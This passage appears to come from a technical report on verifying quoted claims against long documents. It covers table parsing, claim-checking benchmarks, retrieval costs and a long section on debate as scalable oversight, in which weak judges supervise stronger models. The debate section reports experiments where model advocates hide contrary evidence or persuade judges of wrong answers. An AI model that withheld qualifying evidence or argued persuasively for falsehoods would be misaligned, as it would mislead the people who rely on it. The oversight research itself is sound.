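| A merged heading stays with only its first column | "Untreated" loses "Relapses / patients" | The two columns may not look comparable |
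| The program cuts the document between table and note | The judge gets one without the other | The 40% appears to cover everyone |
| The caption disappears | "Within six months" is gone | The figures appear to cover the whole trial |

In company accounts, "in thousands of dollars" often appears only in the caption above a table. If a program separates the caption from the table when it splits the document, every amount will appear a thousand times too small. The program should keep a table, its caption and its notes in one piece or, if the table is too long, repeat the caption, headings and notes in every piece.

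Web pages and Word files are easier to process, but a program can still misread them. If the file doesn't label its captions and notes, Böschen's program treats a one-sentence paragraph before a table as the caption and a paragraph of fewer than six sentences after the table as the note, so it would miss a longer note. By default, it also puts a merged cell's text in only the first of the cells that were merged, but users can set it to copy the text to all of them.

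A zero lost when a program reads a table could make two compatible statements seem to conflict. One of Böschen's example tables gives a standard error of .06, but the program's output has 0.6. From that, the program calculated a p-value of 0.84 and flagged it as inconsistent with the 0.075 in the table. The correct standard error would have given about 0.046, which is much closer to 0.075.

### How well current systems read tables

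Lin, Low and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, tested language models on clinical trial plans with a median length of 122 pages. The models ran as agents that could open pages, run code and decide what to do next. In one task, which used 37 of the plans, the models had to find and reproduce tables showing which tests patients undergo at which visit. Footnote markers earned credit only if they were on the correct row, cell or visit.

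| Model | Test and visit matched (F1) | Note markers in the right place (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.8 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.9 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.5 | 42.5 |

Models scored zero on pages they failed to find, but this doesn't explain most of the errors. In a version of the task that gave them the right page, the best score for note markers was only 85.3.

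In 58.9% of the runs with errors, the main problem was table structure, most often marks in the wrong cells. One misread merged cell could shift every later mark on the page. The relevant text was missing or garbled in up to 31.5% of the PDFs, depending on the task, so the model had to read an image of the page.

Table 3 is far simpler than these schedules, and a strong model would probably read it correctly. The results matter more for long reports with dozens of tables, where a misplaced note could lead a model to apply a limit to the wrong result.

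In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested document converters and language models on 4,317 pages. They work for LlamaIndex, whose own converter came first, with 94.6 out of 100 on tables. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 92.8.

Doulcet and colleagues wanted any error that could mislead a reader, such as a changed number or swapped headings, to lower these scores by at least ten points. Older measures averaged over the page, so a single wrong digit hardly affected the result. The new scores are therefore not percentages of correct cells, and an average of 94.6 could mean one misleading error on as many as half of the pages. If a table cell decides the verdict on a quotation, it's worth checking that cell against an image of the original page.

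### Benchmarks for checking claims against tables

FEVEROUS (2021) tested systems on checking claims against sentences and table cells in Wikipedia. SciTab (2023) used tables from scientific papers. The false claims in such benchmarks are usually edited versions of true ones, and the edited wording can give away the answer.

Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*, left the claims unchanged and edited the evidence. They took claims from 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine, along with the tables or figures those claims discussed. Annotators then changed a cell, swapped two headings or made a similar edit so that the evidence no longer supported the claim. The full collection has 1,633 examples, and 14 teams entered the competition.

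The main measure was pair accuracy, which gives credit for a claim only if the system is right about both the original and the altered evidence. Random guessing would score 25%. The two best systems reached 98.1% by comparing the two versions. The best system that judged each version separately reached 73.8%. When the two leading teams removed the comparison in their own tests, their scores fell from 95.7% to 74.4% and from 94.3% to 82.7%.

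Someone checking a quotation has only one version of the table, so 73.8% is the more relevant figure. That system, which used Python code to check conditions in the claim, judged 86.5% of the individual examples correctly. At that accuracy, it would misjudge roughly one table in every seven or eight.

A perfect score still wouldn't show that a system can find the limits of a claim. Given sentence 12 and Table 3, the correct answer in this benchmark would be "supported", because the columns add up to a 40% reduction. The system could give that answer without considering what the row for older patients means by itself. Ho and colleagues also gave each system the relevant table, so it didn't have to search for one, and they left out appendices.

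*Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025) covers materials science, medicine and finance, but it defines a table as a caption and a grid of cells. That definition would leave out the note about the 60 missing patients unless the note was inside the caption or a cell. *Table-Text Alignment* (2025) is closer to what the doctor needs because it tests whether a model selects the cells that a verdict depends on. A model can reach the right verdict from the wrong cells, and earlier work on systems that selected evidence reported only whether the verdict was right.

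In company accounts, the notes explain how the company arrived at its figures and what those figures leave out. *FinanceQA* (2025) includes such notes in its questions about American companies' annual filings. However, the models received only the relevant parts of each filing, so it doesn't test whether a model would look for the right note in a complete one. Some questions require a model to recognize that a figure is missing. One is about Costco's variable lease assets, but the filing gives only variable lease costs.

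*FinVerBench* (2026) tests whether models can verify financial statements. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best calibration, but comparing rounded and unrounded figures showed that this was partly an artifact of the benchmark. Rounding can also cause false alarms when a judge checks a quotation. A table that gives 39.6% doesn't contradict a sentence that gives 40%, so the judge's instructions should allow for rounding.

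### Using the document's structure as a guide

Limits usually appear in table notes, the limitations section and corrections, so a program can always send all of these to the judge without searching for them, even if they share no words with the claim. The note about the 60 patients scored only 0.7 against sentence 12, but this rule would include it.

The program can also follow references to tables. *TableTale* (2026) finds paragraphs that mention a table by number and links phrases in them to particular cells, rows or columns. If the paragraph containing sentence 12 mentions Table 3, the program should send the judge the whole table and its notes, just as it would follow a reference from one contract clause to another.

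It's safer to search the whole discussion section than to look only for a heading called "Limitations". *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles*, a plan for a study of three leading American medical journals, lists ten forms that limitations take in discussion sections. Only three have a subheading. Four don't use the word "limitations", and may instead mention bias or give reasons to interpret the results cautiously.

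A missing limitations section is poor evidence that a study has no limitations. According to *Automatic categorization of self-acknowledged limitations in randomized controlled trial publications*, earlier estimates of the share of biomedical papers that acknowledge limitations range from 17% to 73%.

Some systems search only the likely sections. A prompt in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) has a model choose sections such as the discussion and conclusion, explain its choice and continue until it has found every stated limitation. On the trial report, the model might not read either sentence 15, which comes three sentences after the quoted claim, or the older patients' row, which is in a table.

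*What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of limitations sections in language-processing papers, acknowledges that it missed limitations stated elsewhere. It also notes that these sections often refer to methods and tables described earlier, so a model given only the limitations section may not understand it.

There is little direct evidence that this kind of guidance helps. The closest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who gave Qwen3.8-27B a written guide for each task. The guides explained how trial plans usually organize and cross-reference information, what a correct answer looks like and how to check it. For most tasks, a second session of the model audited the first one's draft against the document. The table gives the F1 scores for three tasks. The first column is calculated from the total gains they report.

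| Information to extract | Model alone | With the guide | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join the trial | 67.1 | 72.2 | 82.3 |
| The trial's objectives | 56.0 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| What the trial measures | 46.7 | 62.0 | 65.5 |

On the schedule tables, the model's score for note markers rose from 42.5 to 78.6. Much of the gain may have come from better formatting, because the guides explained the expected format as well as where to look, and most of the scoring required nearly exact wording.

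Strong models may not need much help finding the right pages. With one exception, the seven strongest agents opened at least 84.8% of the necessary pages in every task without a guide. Their mistakes came mostly from misreading or miscopying those pages. Guidance about where to look probably helps more when a model is weak or a program sends the judge only a shortlist.

Lin and colleagues also compared the agents with a conventional pipeline that retrieved passages and passed them to the same models. The six strongest agents scored between 74.7 and 86.8 when matching tests to visits in the schedule tables, while the pipeline scored between 19.8 and 51.5 with the same six models. The agents could also look at page images and change their approach, so retrieval alone may not explain the difference. Still, the result is a good reason to give the judge a complete table whenever the search finds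 one of its rows.

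## Giving the search to an opponent

A model that has quoted sentence 12 to support its answer has no incentive to find sentence 310, which qualifies or contradicts the quoted claim. Someone checking the quotation can instead give the search to a second model that argues for the opposite answer, since finding sentence 310 would help that model win. Researchers call this arrangement debate and study it mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do.

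Suppose two models have read the whole trial report, but the judge, a person or a weaker model, has not. The defender argues that the 70-year-old patient should take the treatment, and the opponent argues against it. In each round, both write an argument that can include quotations, and a program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the report exactly. After a few rounds, the judge chooses an answer based only on the arguments. If the defender quotes sentence 12, the opponent can reply with sentence 310, and the judge learns about older patients without opening the report.

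The pressure to win can come from the prompt, from keeping only the most persuasive of several drafts, or from training on judges' decisions.

Experiments usually compare debate with a setup in which a single advocate, either a model or a person, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The researchers assign the advocate the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge.

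### Debates about long stories

The best-known experiments use QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most of the texts they use are science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, so a judge can't answer from general knowledge. The models in these experiments are now several generations old.

The earliest of these experiments was reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Fourteen writers argued for a right or wrong answer to a question about a story and picked one to three short snippets as evidence. Then 194 online workers chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the snippets. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

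A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges who saw the story and snippets were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, which is not a significant difference. They abstained in the remaining cases.

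Despite their titles, these papers are mildly encouraging for passage search. They found that persuasive prose didn't help, but the first also found that well-chosen quotations did.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them from a university debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation, and an advocate arguing alone could write twice as much. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo for the debaters and kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Twenty-one people judged 47 questions, and language models judged a larger set. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

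| Debaters and judges | Debate | Single advocate | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4 judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo judged by GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

GPT-4 may have shown no gain because it was poor at finding new evidence. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% when people debated.

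The single advocate is an easy baseline to beat because the researchers make it argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested advocates that chose their own answers. Judges believed these advocates as readily when they chose the wrong answer as when they chose the right one. With an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

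Debate still did worse than letting the judge read the text. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it had the story, and Kenton and colleagues also found that debate didn't beat giving the judge the article. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether model judges could spot claims that a source didn't support. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, was below 0.59 without the source and at least 0.775 with it. A doctor who can give the judge the whole trial report should therefore do so, and use an opponent only as an additional searcher.

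### Finding, quoting and recognising the passage

Both teams read through the sessions in which human judges chose wrongly and recorded the causes. A session could have several.

| Cause of a wrong decision | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debate: the side that was right used its evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Debate: the judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
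| Single advocate: the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of it | 52% | 74% |

The most common problem in debates was finding or choosing the passage. Khan and colleagues report that the story often contained a quotation that would have settled the question, but the debater defending the correct answer didn't use it. Such failures contributed to a wrong decision in about 7% of all debates in Michael and colleagues' study and 8% in Khan's. With a single advocate, missing evidence contributed to a wrong decision in about 14% and 16% of sessions, respectively. Adding an opponent seems to have roughly halved the rate of these errors. Debaters may also have missed decisive passages in debates that the judge decided correctly.

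When a single advocate shows no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the advocate is hiding it. Asking questions often didn't help.

Limits on quotation length probably did little harm. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the two sides together quoted an average of 362 of the 500 characters allowed per round, and a whole debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Sentence 310 has 44 characters, so an opponent could easily quote it and the sentences that explain "this benefit".

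Some limits on a claim aren't stated in any one passage. Khan and colleagues judged that in 26% of the wrongly decided debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. For example, if the trial report never mentioned whether anyone over 80 took part, an opponent would have no sentence to quote.

Khan and colleagues also gave model judges only the quotations, without the arguments. Accuracy rose, because the arguments had helped the wrong side more than the right one. Accuracy fell when judges saw the arguments without the quotations. An opponent used to check a quotation should therefore return passages with little or no commentary.

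### Follow-ups with stronger models

Several newer experiments test opponents without hiding a long text from the judge, so they say more about judging than about search.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic raised the judge's average F1 by 14 points over hearing the proposer alone when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged, and by about 16 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 in those roles. The critic made no difference in two pairings of smaller models. It helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them.

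Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. If the same holds for quotations, a single reply from an opponent would provide most of the benefit and take less work than a full debate.

Elasky and colleagues also note that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the story, which suggests that part of the advantage came from retrieving evidence rather than from better reasoning. That is a drawback for anyone who wants debate to improve judgement, but not for someone searching a document for qualifications, because that search depends on retrieving evidence.

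In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with a single advocate. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. An opponent's reply may therefore be safer to show to a person than to a weaker model.

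### An opponent, a neutral checker or self-review

A neutral checker carries out the whole-document scan described earlier. In self-review, the model that chose the quotation checks whether it left anything out.

| Searcher | Instruction | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Show that the conclusion doesn't follow | Exaggerates, and omits what hurts its own case |
| Neutral checker | Copy everything that limits the claim | Stops after a few finds |
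| Self-review | Check your own quotation for omissions | Repeats the mistakes of the original search |

None of the experiments above measured how many qualifying statements each searcher finds in the same documents. The closest comparison is *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), which used 300 real claims and small open models. Its procedures included a single neutral judge and a "Tribunal", in which an advocate quoted evidence, a challenger quoted counter-evidence and missing qualifications, and a program checked the quotations. An auditor then assessed each quotation without knowing who had proposed it or what it was supposed to show.

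The smallest judge was right on 186 claims. Taking the majority of five readings by the same model raised this to 196, and using the Tribunal's verdict instead of the single judge's whenever the Tribunal reached one raised it to 195. The Tribunal alone was right on at most 164, because it abstained on almost half of the claims. So opposition did no better than asking the neutral judge five times, at a similar cost. But every procedure received the same packet of evidence and couldn't search for more, which removes most of the advantage an opponent would have in a 500-sentence report.

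The case for self-review is weaker. Earlier research summarised by Pavlíček and colleagues found that a model reviewing its own answer without new information changes right answers to wrong ones at least as often as it corrects wrong ones. Self-review works better with reliable outside feedback or when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A model that reopens the trial report gets new information if it had looked at only part of the report before. Still, a fresh session given the whole report and the claim, but not the earlier reasoning, takes about as much work and is less tied to the original choice.

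The two sides can also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked together to resolve their disagreement, and weak judges did better than they did with debate in 10 of 12 conditions. A neutral scan is the better default for checking a quotation, but an opponent is worth adding when missing a qualification would have serious consequences.

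### Objections

An opponent may present a harmless sentence as a damaging qualification. If the trial report contained the sentence "This benefit was absent in women," referring to better sleep, an opponent could quote it alone and claim that treatment doesn't prevent relapse in women. The quotation would pass the program's check, which confirms only that the words are in the report. Similarly, in the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, both sides quoted the same line about a spaceship's "masters", and one used it to argue that the masters were bounty hunters, whom the story never mentions.

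The defender can reply by quoting the sentence about sleep. Khan and colleagues found that debaters had an advantage when they argued for the right answer, and that this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. Single advocates, however, gained more from added persuasiveness when they were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also reports that, in conversations with language models, people who were unsure at the start found true and false positions equally persuasive. A judge who hasn't read the report will often be unsure, so it is safer to show the judge each quotation with its surrounding text but, as with Pavlíček's auditor, without the opponent's interpretation. The judge can then use the labels described earlier to decide whether the quotation changes the claim.

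Another objection is that both sides may miss the same passage, because models make similar mistakes. In one study that Pavlíček and colleagues cite, when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. And neither side can quote the note to Table 3 if file conversion has deleted it.

The problem is worse than the objection suggests, because the defender has no reason to report a qualification even if it finds one. If each model independently finds 70% of the qualifying statements, two neutral checkers would together find 91%, but a debate would bring out only the opponent's 70%. Adding a second opponent from another model family might help, as might requiring new quotations in every round. Without such a rule, models tend to repeat themselves. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play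 Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a single advocate trained to persuade took the vast majority of the quotations in its second speech from its first.

Finally, neither side has a reason to reveal a qualification that weakens both answers. For example, if the defender argues that treatment lowers relapse in older patients and the opponent argues that it makes no difference to them, both do best by leaving out the note about the 60 excluded patients, which weakens both positions. Michael and colleagues' debates had a related problem. In 13% of those that ended in a wrong decision, the question rested on a false assumption or the answer marked as correct was plainly wrong, but each debater still had to defend one of the two answers.

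This problem largely disappears if the opponent only has to show that the quotation doesn't justify the conclusion, without defending an answer of its own. The note about the 60 patients then helps its case. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiment and the challenger in the Tribunal both have roughly this role. The judge also needs to be able to answer that the report doesn't settle the question, or the note will have no effect on the verdict.

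## Recall against the cost of reading

A whole-document scan finds qualifications that a shortlist leaves out, but it requires a strong model to read everything. For one document the size of the trial report, that costs about 12 cents at current prices, and a shortlist saves at most 9 cents. The saving matters more for very long documents, for large numbers of low-stakes claims and for models that handle long input badly.

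### Cost and recall formulas

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, at one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. The cost of a scan is therefore:

scan cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A two-stage search runs a cheap filter over all N units of the document and an expensive judge over the k units that score highest:

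two-stage cost = N × filter's cost per unit + k × judge's cost per unit

A qualifying statement has to get through both stages, so their recalls multiply:

two-stage recall = filter's recall × judge's recall on the statements that pass

Suppose a set of reports contains 100 qualifying statements. A filter with a recall of 0.80 passes 80 of them to the judge, which recognizes 90% of those, or 72, so the two-stage recall is 0.72. If the same judge read everything and still recognized 90%, it would find 90.

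The GPT-4o results from Tan and colleagues fit this formula, with the stages in the opposite order. Redact-and-retry had a hit rate of 63.4%, and the stricter filter kept 90.8% of the altered sentences found. The product is 57.6%, close to the measured rate of 57.1%.

### What the extra recall is worth

Suppose one document in ten holds a qualification that changes the conclusion, and missing it costs $50. The scan's extra recall is then worth:

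(0.90 − 0.72) × 0.10 × $50 = $0.90 per claim

So the scan is the better choice if it costs up to $0.90 more than the two-stage search. For the doctor's patient, a miss could cost far more than $50, and it would be worth paying proportionally more for the scan.

The calculation assumes that the judge does equally well on long input. If its recall fell from 0.90 on a shortlist to 0.80 on the whole report, the extra recall would be worth only $0.40, and at 0.72 it would be worth nothing.

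The judge must also do equally well on the statements the filter would discard, which may be harder to recognize. Sentence 15 shares a word with the quoted claim and describes the same patients, while the note to Table 3 mentions neither relapse nor the 40%. If the judge recognized only half of the statements the filter discards, the scan's recall would be 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.82, and the extra recall would be worth $0.50.

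Checking false alarms can cost more than the tokens. If a person earning $30 an hour spends a minute on each false alarm, two additional ones per claim cost $1.00, which is more than the gain from the scan. A scan that returns many irrelevant passages therefore needs a second judgement before anyone reads its results.

### Prices for the 500-sentence report

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rough conversion of 100 kilobytes of text to 25,000 tokens. At that rate, the trial report's 75,000 characters come to nearly 19,000 tokens, or about 20,000 with sentence numbers and instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The table uses those prices and assumes each shortlisted sentence comes with the four sentences before it. The output figures are guesses that include some reasoning.

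| Design | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the whole report | 20,000 | 2,000 | $0.12 |
| 10 candidates, judged in one call | 2,500 | 1,000 | $0.03 |
| 50 candidates, judged in one call | 10,000 | 2,000 | $0.08 |
| 50 candidates, judged in 50 calls | 40,000 | 5,000 | $0.26 |

The costs leave out the filter because it's almost free. The embedding model used in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) costs $0.02 per million tokens, so embedding the whole report costs $0.0004. A small language model could filter the report instead for about $0.002 in input, based on Claude Haiku 5.5's price of $0.10 per million tokens. GPT-6 Luna has the same price in an earlier OpenAI price list.

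Judging 50 candidates one at a time costs more than twice as much as scanning the report, because every call repeats about 600 tokens of instructions. A two-stage search saves money on a document this short only if the judge sees the candidates together.

Using a different model changes the amounts but not the comparison. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at half the price of Opus 5.5 for both input and output, and GPT-6.2 Astra at twice the price.

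Even the shortlist of ten saves only 9 cents. With the recalls above, that saving outweighs the loss of recall only if a miss costs less than $5. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 minutes for the report, costing $25 at $30 an hour, so filtering makes far more sense when a person does the judging.

If a miss costs $50, the scan's extra recall is worth $0.90 per claim. At Opus 5.5's price, that buys 225,000 tokens of additional reading, about twelve trial reports. For longer documents, the filter is the better choice unless a miss costs more.

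### Cached input and many claims

A program often checks many quotations against one document. With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's computation on the document and charges much less when a later request reuses it. According to OpenAI, the requests must begin with the same text, at least 1,024 tokens long for recent models. The document therefore has to come first in the prompt, and the claim and the conclusion last.

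For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to cache text for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. Reading the cached text costs a twentieth of the normal price. The next table uses the five-minute prices for 20 claims about the trial report and ignores the few uncached tokens in each claim.

| Design | First claim | Each later claim | All 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
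| Scan without caching | $0.12 | $0.12 | $2.40 |
| Scan with caching | $0.14 | $0.044 | $0.98 |
| 10 candidates in one call | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.60 |
| 50 candidates in one call | $0.08 | $0.08 | $1.60 |

With caching, the scan is cheaper than a shortlist of 50. The shortlist is different for every claim, so the judge reads it at full price, while rereading the cached report costs $0.004. Even ten candidates cost more to read, at $0.01. The shortlist of ten is still slightly cheaper overall, but only because the judge is assumed to write less about it.

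Asking about each of the 20 claims in a separate call is probably worth the additional input, which costs less than half a cent per claim. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o once about a document with two contradictions, it never found both.

Redact-and-retry needed about three more readings for each document that GPT-4o flagged. Each deletion changes the text, so the program can't reuse the cache past the first deleted sentence. If the program instead kept the document intact and added a list of the sentences already found to the end of the prompt, it could reuse the whole cached document each time.

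Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. It charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, even if most of the prompt is cached, so a program that uses Haiku as a filter should split longer documents.

### Retrieval compared with long-context reading

Researchers usually compare retrieval with long-context reading by asking questions about documents and counting right answers. Retrieval probably does better in these comparisons than it would in a search for qualifications, because a question about a robot's stopping time specifies the information to look for, while a quoted claim doesn't indicate what might limit it.

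Hamilton and colleagues asked 162 safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm, using two small models from OpenAI. The models received either passages retrieved from the three manuals or all the manuals at once. Averaged over the two models, the results were:

| Method | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by shared words | 60.8% | 8,569 | $0.0046 |
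| Retrieval by meaning | 65.4% | 8,399 | $0.0045 |
| All three manuals | 73.1% | 247,754 | $0.1181 |

Reading everything cost 26 times as much as retrieval by meaning, and each additional correct answer cost about $1.50. That's cheap if a wrong answer could injure someone. The costs match the prices for uncached input, but the manuals came in the same order every time, so a program could have cached them. If cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, reading everything would cost about three times as much as retrieval. Reading everything was no slower than retrieval in the experiment.

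With all the manuals in one long prompt, a model still missed some answers that retrieval got right. In 52 of 324 pairs of answers, only the long-prompt answer was right, and in 27, only the answer from retrieval by meaning was right. A model given all the manuals can overlook a passage that it would have used in a short excerpt. The scoring was also flawed, because GPT-5 Pro marked some answers wrong for correctly saying that the manuals didn't settle the question.

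*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), a survey, reports that retrieval does better when the evidence is sparse, provided that the retrieval is accurate, and that long-context models do better when the evidence is spread evenly across documents. The four places that matter in the trial report are sparse, but the quoted claim is a poor query for finding them, so retrieval is not accurate here.

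If a program uses a shortlist, it should probably keep the search simple and preserve the order of the text. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) compared two elaborate pipelines with a method that retrieves passages and presents them in their original order. With the same number of tokens, the simple method did as well or better. In the trial report, sentence 309 would then come before sentence 310, where it helps to explain "this benefit".

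### Systems that choose between the two

Some systems decide for each question whether to retrieve passages or read the whole document. The simplest, Self-Route, tries retrieval first and reads the document only if the model responds that the question can't be answered from the passages. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises this for relying on the model's assessment of its own answer, which can be overconfident or too cautious. In the paper's system, Pre-Route, a model decides before any retrieval, using the question, the document's title, type and length, and a short opening passage.

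The expected cost of such a system is:

cost = routing cost + p × cost of reading everything + (1 − p) × cost of retrieval

The table gives some results on LaRA, a collection of questions about long documents, with answers scored from 0 to 4. The percentages are values of p, the share of questions for which the system reads the whole document. The largest model did the routing for Pre-Route.

| Model answering | Always retrieve | Always read everything | Self-Route | Pre-Route |
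|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.70 | 2.13 | 2.22 (34%) | 2.71 (5%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.13 | 2.98 | 3.04 (28%) | 3.16 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.18 | 3.37 | 3.20 (34%) | 3.31 (34%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.39 (41%) | 3.47 (29%) |

The two larger models did better with the whole document than with retrieved passages, but the smallest did much worse. This is direct evidence that a judge may not do equally well on long input. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones would probably gain more from reading everything, but it makes sense to test a small, cheap model on long documents before using it to scan them.

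With Qwen3-235B, Pre-Route read everything for only 29% of questions but matched the score for always reading everything. On LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice test that Chen and colleagues hadn't used to develop the system, it scored 0.49, against 0.47 for always reading everything and 0.46 for both Self-Route and retrieval. Each routing decision cost about a tenth of a cent.

These savings probably wouldn't carry over to checking quotations. You usually can't tell from a trial report's title, length or opening lines whether it limits its main result for older patients. If a router sent 29% of claims about reports like this one to a scan and the rest to a shortlist of ten, the average cost would be about 6 cents instead of 12. But if its choices were unrelated to which reports contain qualifications, average recall would be 0.77 instead of 0.90. Under the earlier assumptions, that drop in recall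 would lose $0.64 per claim to save 6 cents.

Waiting for a sign of failure is worse. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) describes a router that accepts the answer from retrieval when its entropy is low (roughly, when the model is confident in it). A model given sentence 12 and nine restatements could be very confident that nothing limits the claim.

A program could instead scan the document whenever the shortlist contains no qualification. If only one document in ten has a qualification and the shortlist's recall is 0.72, the shortlist will contain one for 7.2% of documents, and the program will scan the other 92.8%. The average cost is then $0.03 + 0.928 × $0.12, or about 14 cents, compared with 12 cents for scanning every document from the start. At these prices, trying the shortlist first saves money only if it settles more than a quarter of the claims.

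### CEBench on contracts

*CEBench* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured cost and accuracy on confidentiality agreements by running 400 questions from ContractNLI through four models of the time. Its results seem to favour retrieval strongly.

| Model | F1 with retrieval | F1 with five fixed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.959 | 0.890 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.913 | 0.912 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.887 | 0.863 |
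| GPT-4 | 0.951 | 0.933 |

Retrieval used an average of 1,276 input tokens per question, compared with 5,039 for the fixed examples. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, did best of all with retrieval and cost $0.0003 per question.

However, the retrieved text came from the training set, so the benchmark compares two ways of choosing worked examples. Neither involves searching the agreement being asked about or reading all of it. In both, the model received a short excerpt around the relevant passage, and Sun and colleagues limited each question to 1,000 tokens. An exception several pages away would usually have been outside the excerpt.

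The design may also make retrieval look better than it is. Because ContractNLI reuses its 17 hypotheses, a search of the training set can return the same hypothesis with its usual answer, which a model could repeat. CEBench shows that a small model with well-chosen examples can beat a larger one at a fraction of the price, which is useful when choosing a judge, but not that a shortlist finds as many exceptions as a full reading.

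### Sampling the discarded text

The value of a scan depends on the filter's recall, which nobody can calculate from the returned candidates alone. Lawyers have the same problem when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the discarded documents and calculate the share that is relevant, called the elusion rate.

Suppose the software finds 800 relevant documents and discards 100,000. If 3 of 1,500 documents sampled from the discards are relevant, the elusion rate is 0.2%, which suggests that the software missed about 200 relevant documents and that its recall is about 80%. Even if a sample of n discarded documents contains no relevant ones, a common rule of thumb is that the elusion rate could be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. For a sample of 300, that is 1%, or 1,000 of the 100,000 discarded documents.

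For a single report, the sample has to be nearly as large as the discarded text. Suppose the filter discards 450 of the trial report's 500 sentences, and someone reads 300 of the 450, chosen at random, and finds nothing that qualifies the claim. The table gives the chance of that result for different numbers of missed qualifications, assuming the reader recognizes every one in the sample.

| Qualifications among the 450 | Chance that all are in the unread 150 |
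|---|---|
| One | 150/450 = 33% |
| Two | 150/450 × 149/449 = 11% |
| Three | 150/450 × 149/449 × 148/448 = about 4% |

If a reader checks two-thirds of the 450 discarded sentences and finds no qualifications, three missed qualifications are unlikely, but two remain plausible. If the shortlist contained sentences 15 and 310, two misses would mean a recall of only 50%. To rule out even a single miss at the usual 5% level, the reader would have to check 428 of the discarded sentences, so it would make sense to read the remaining 22 as well.

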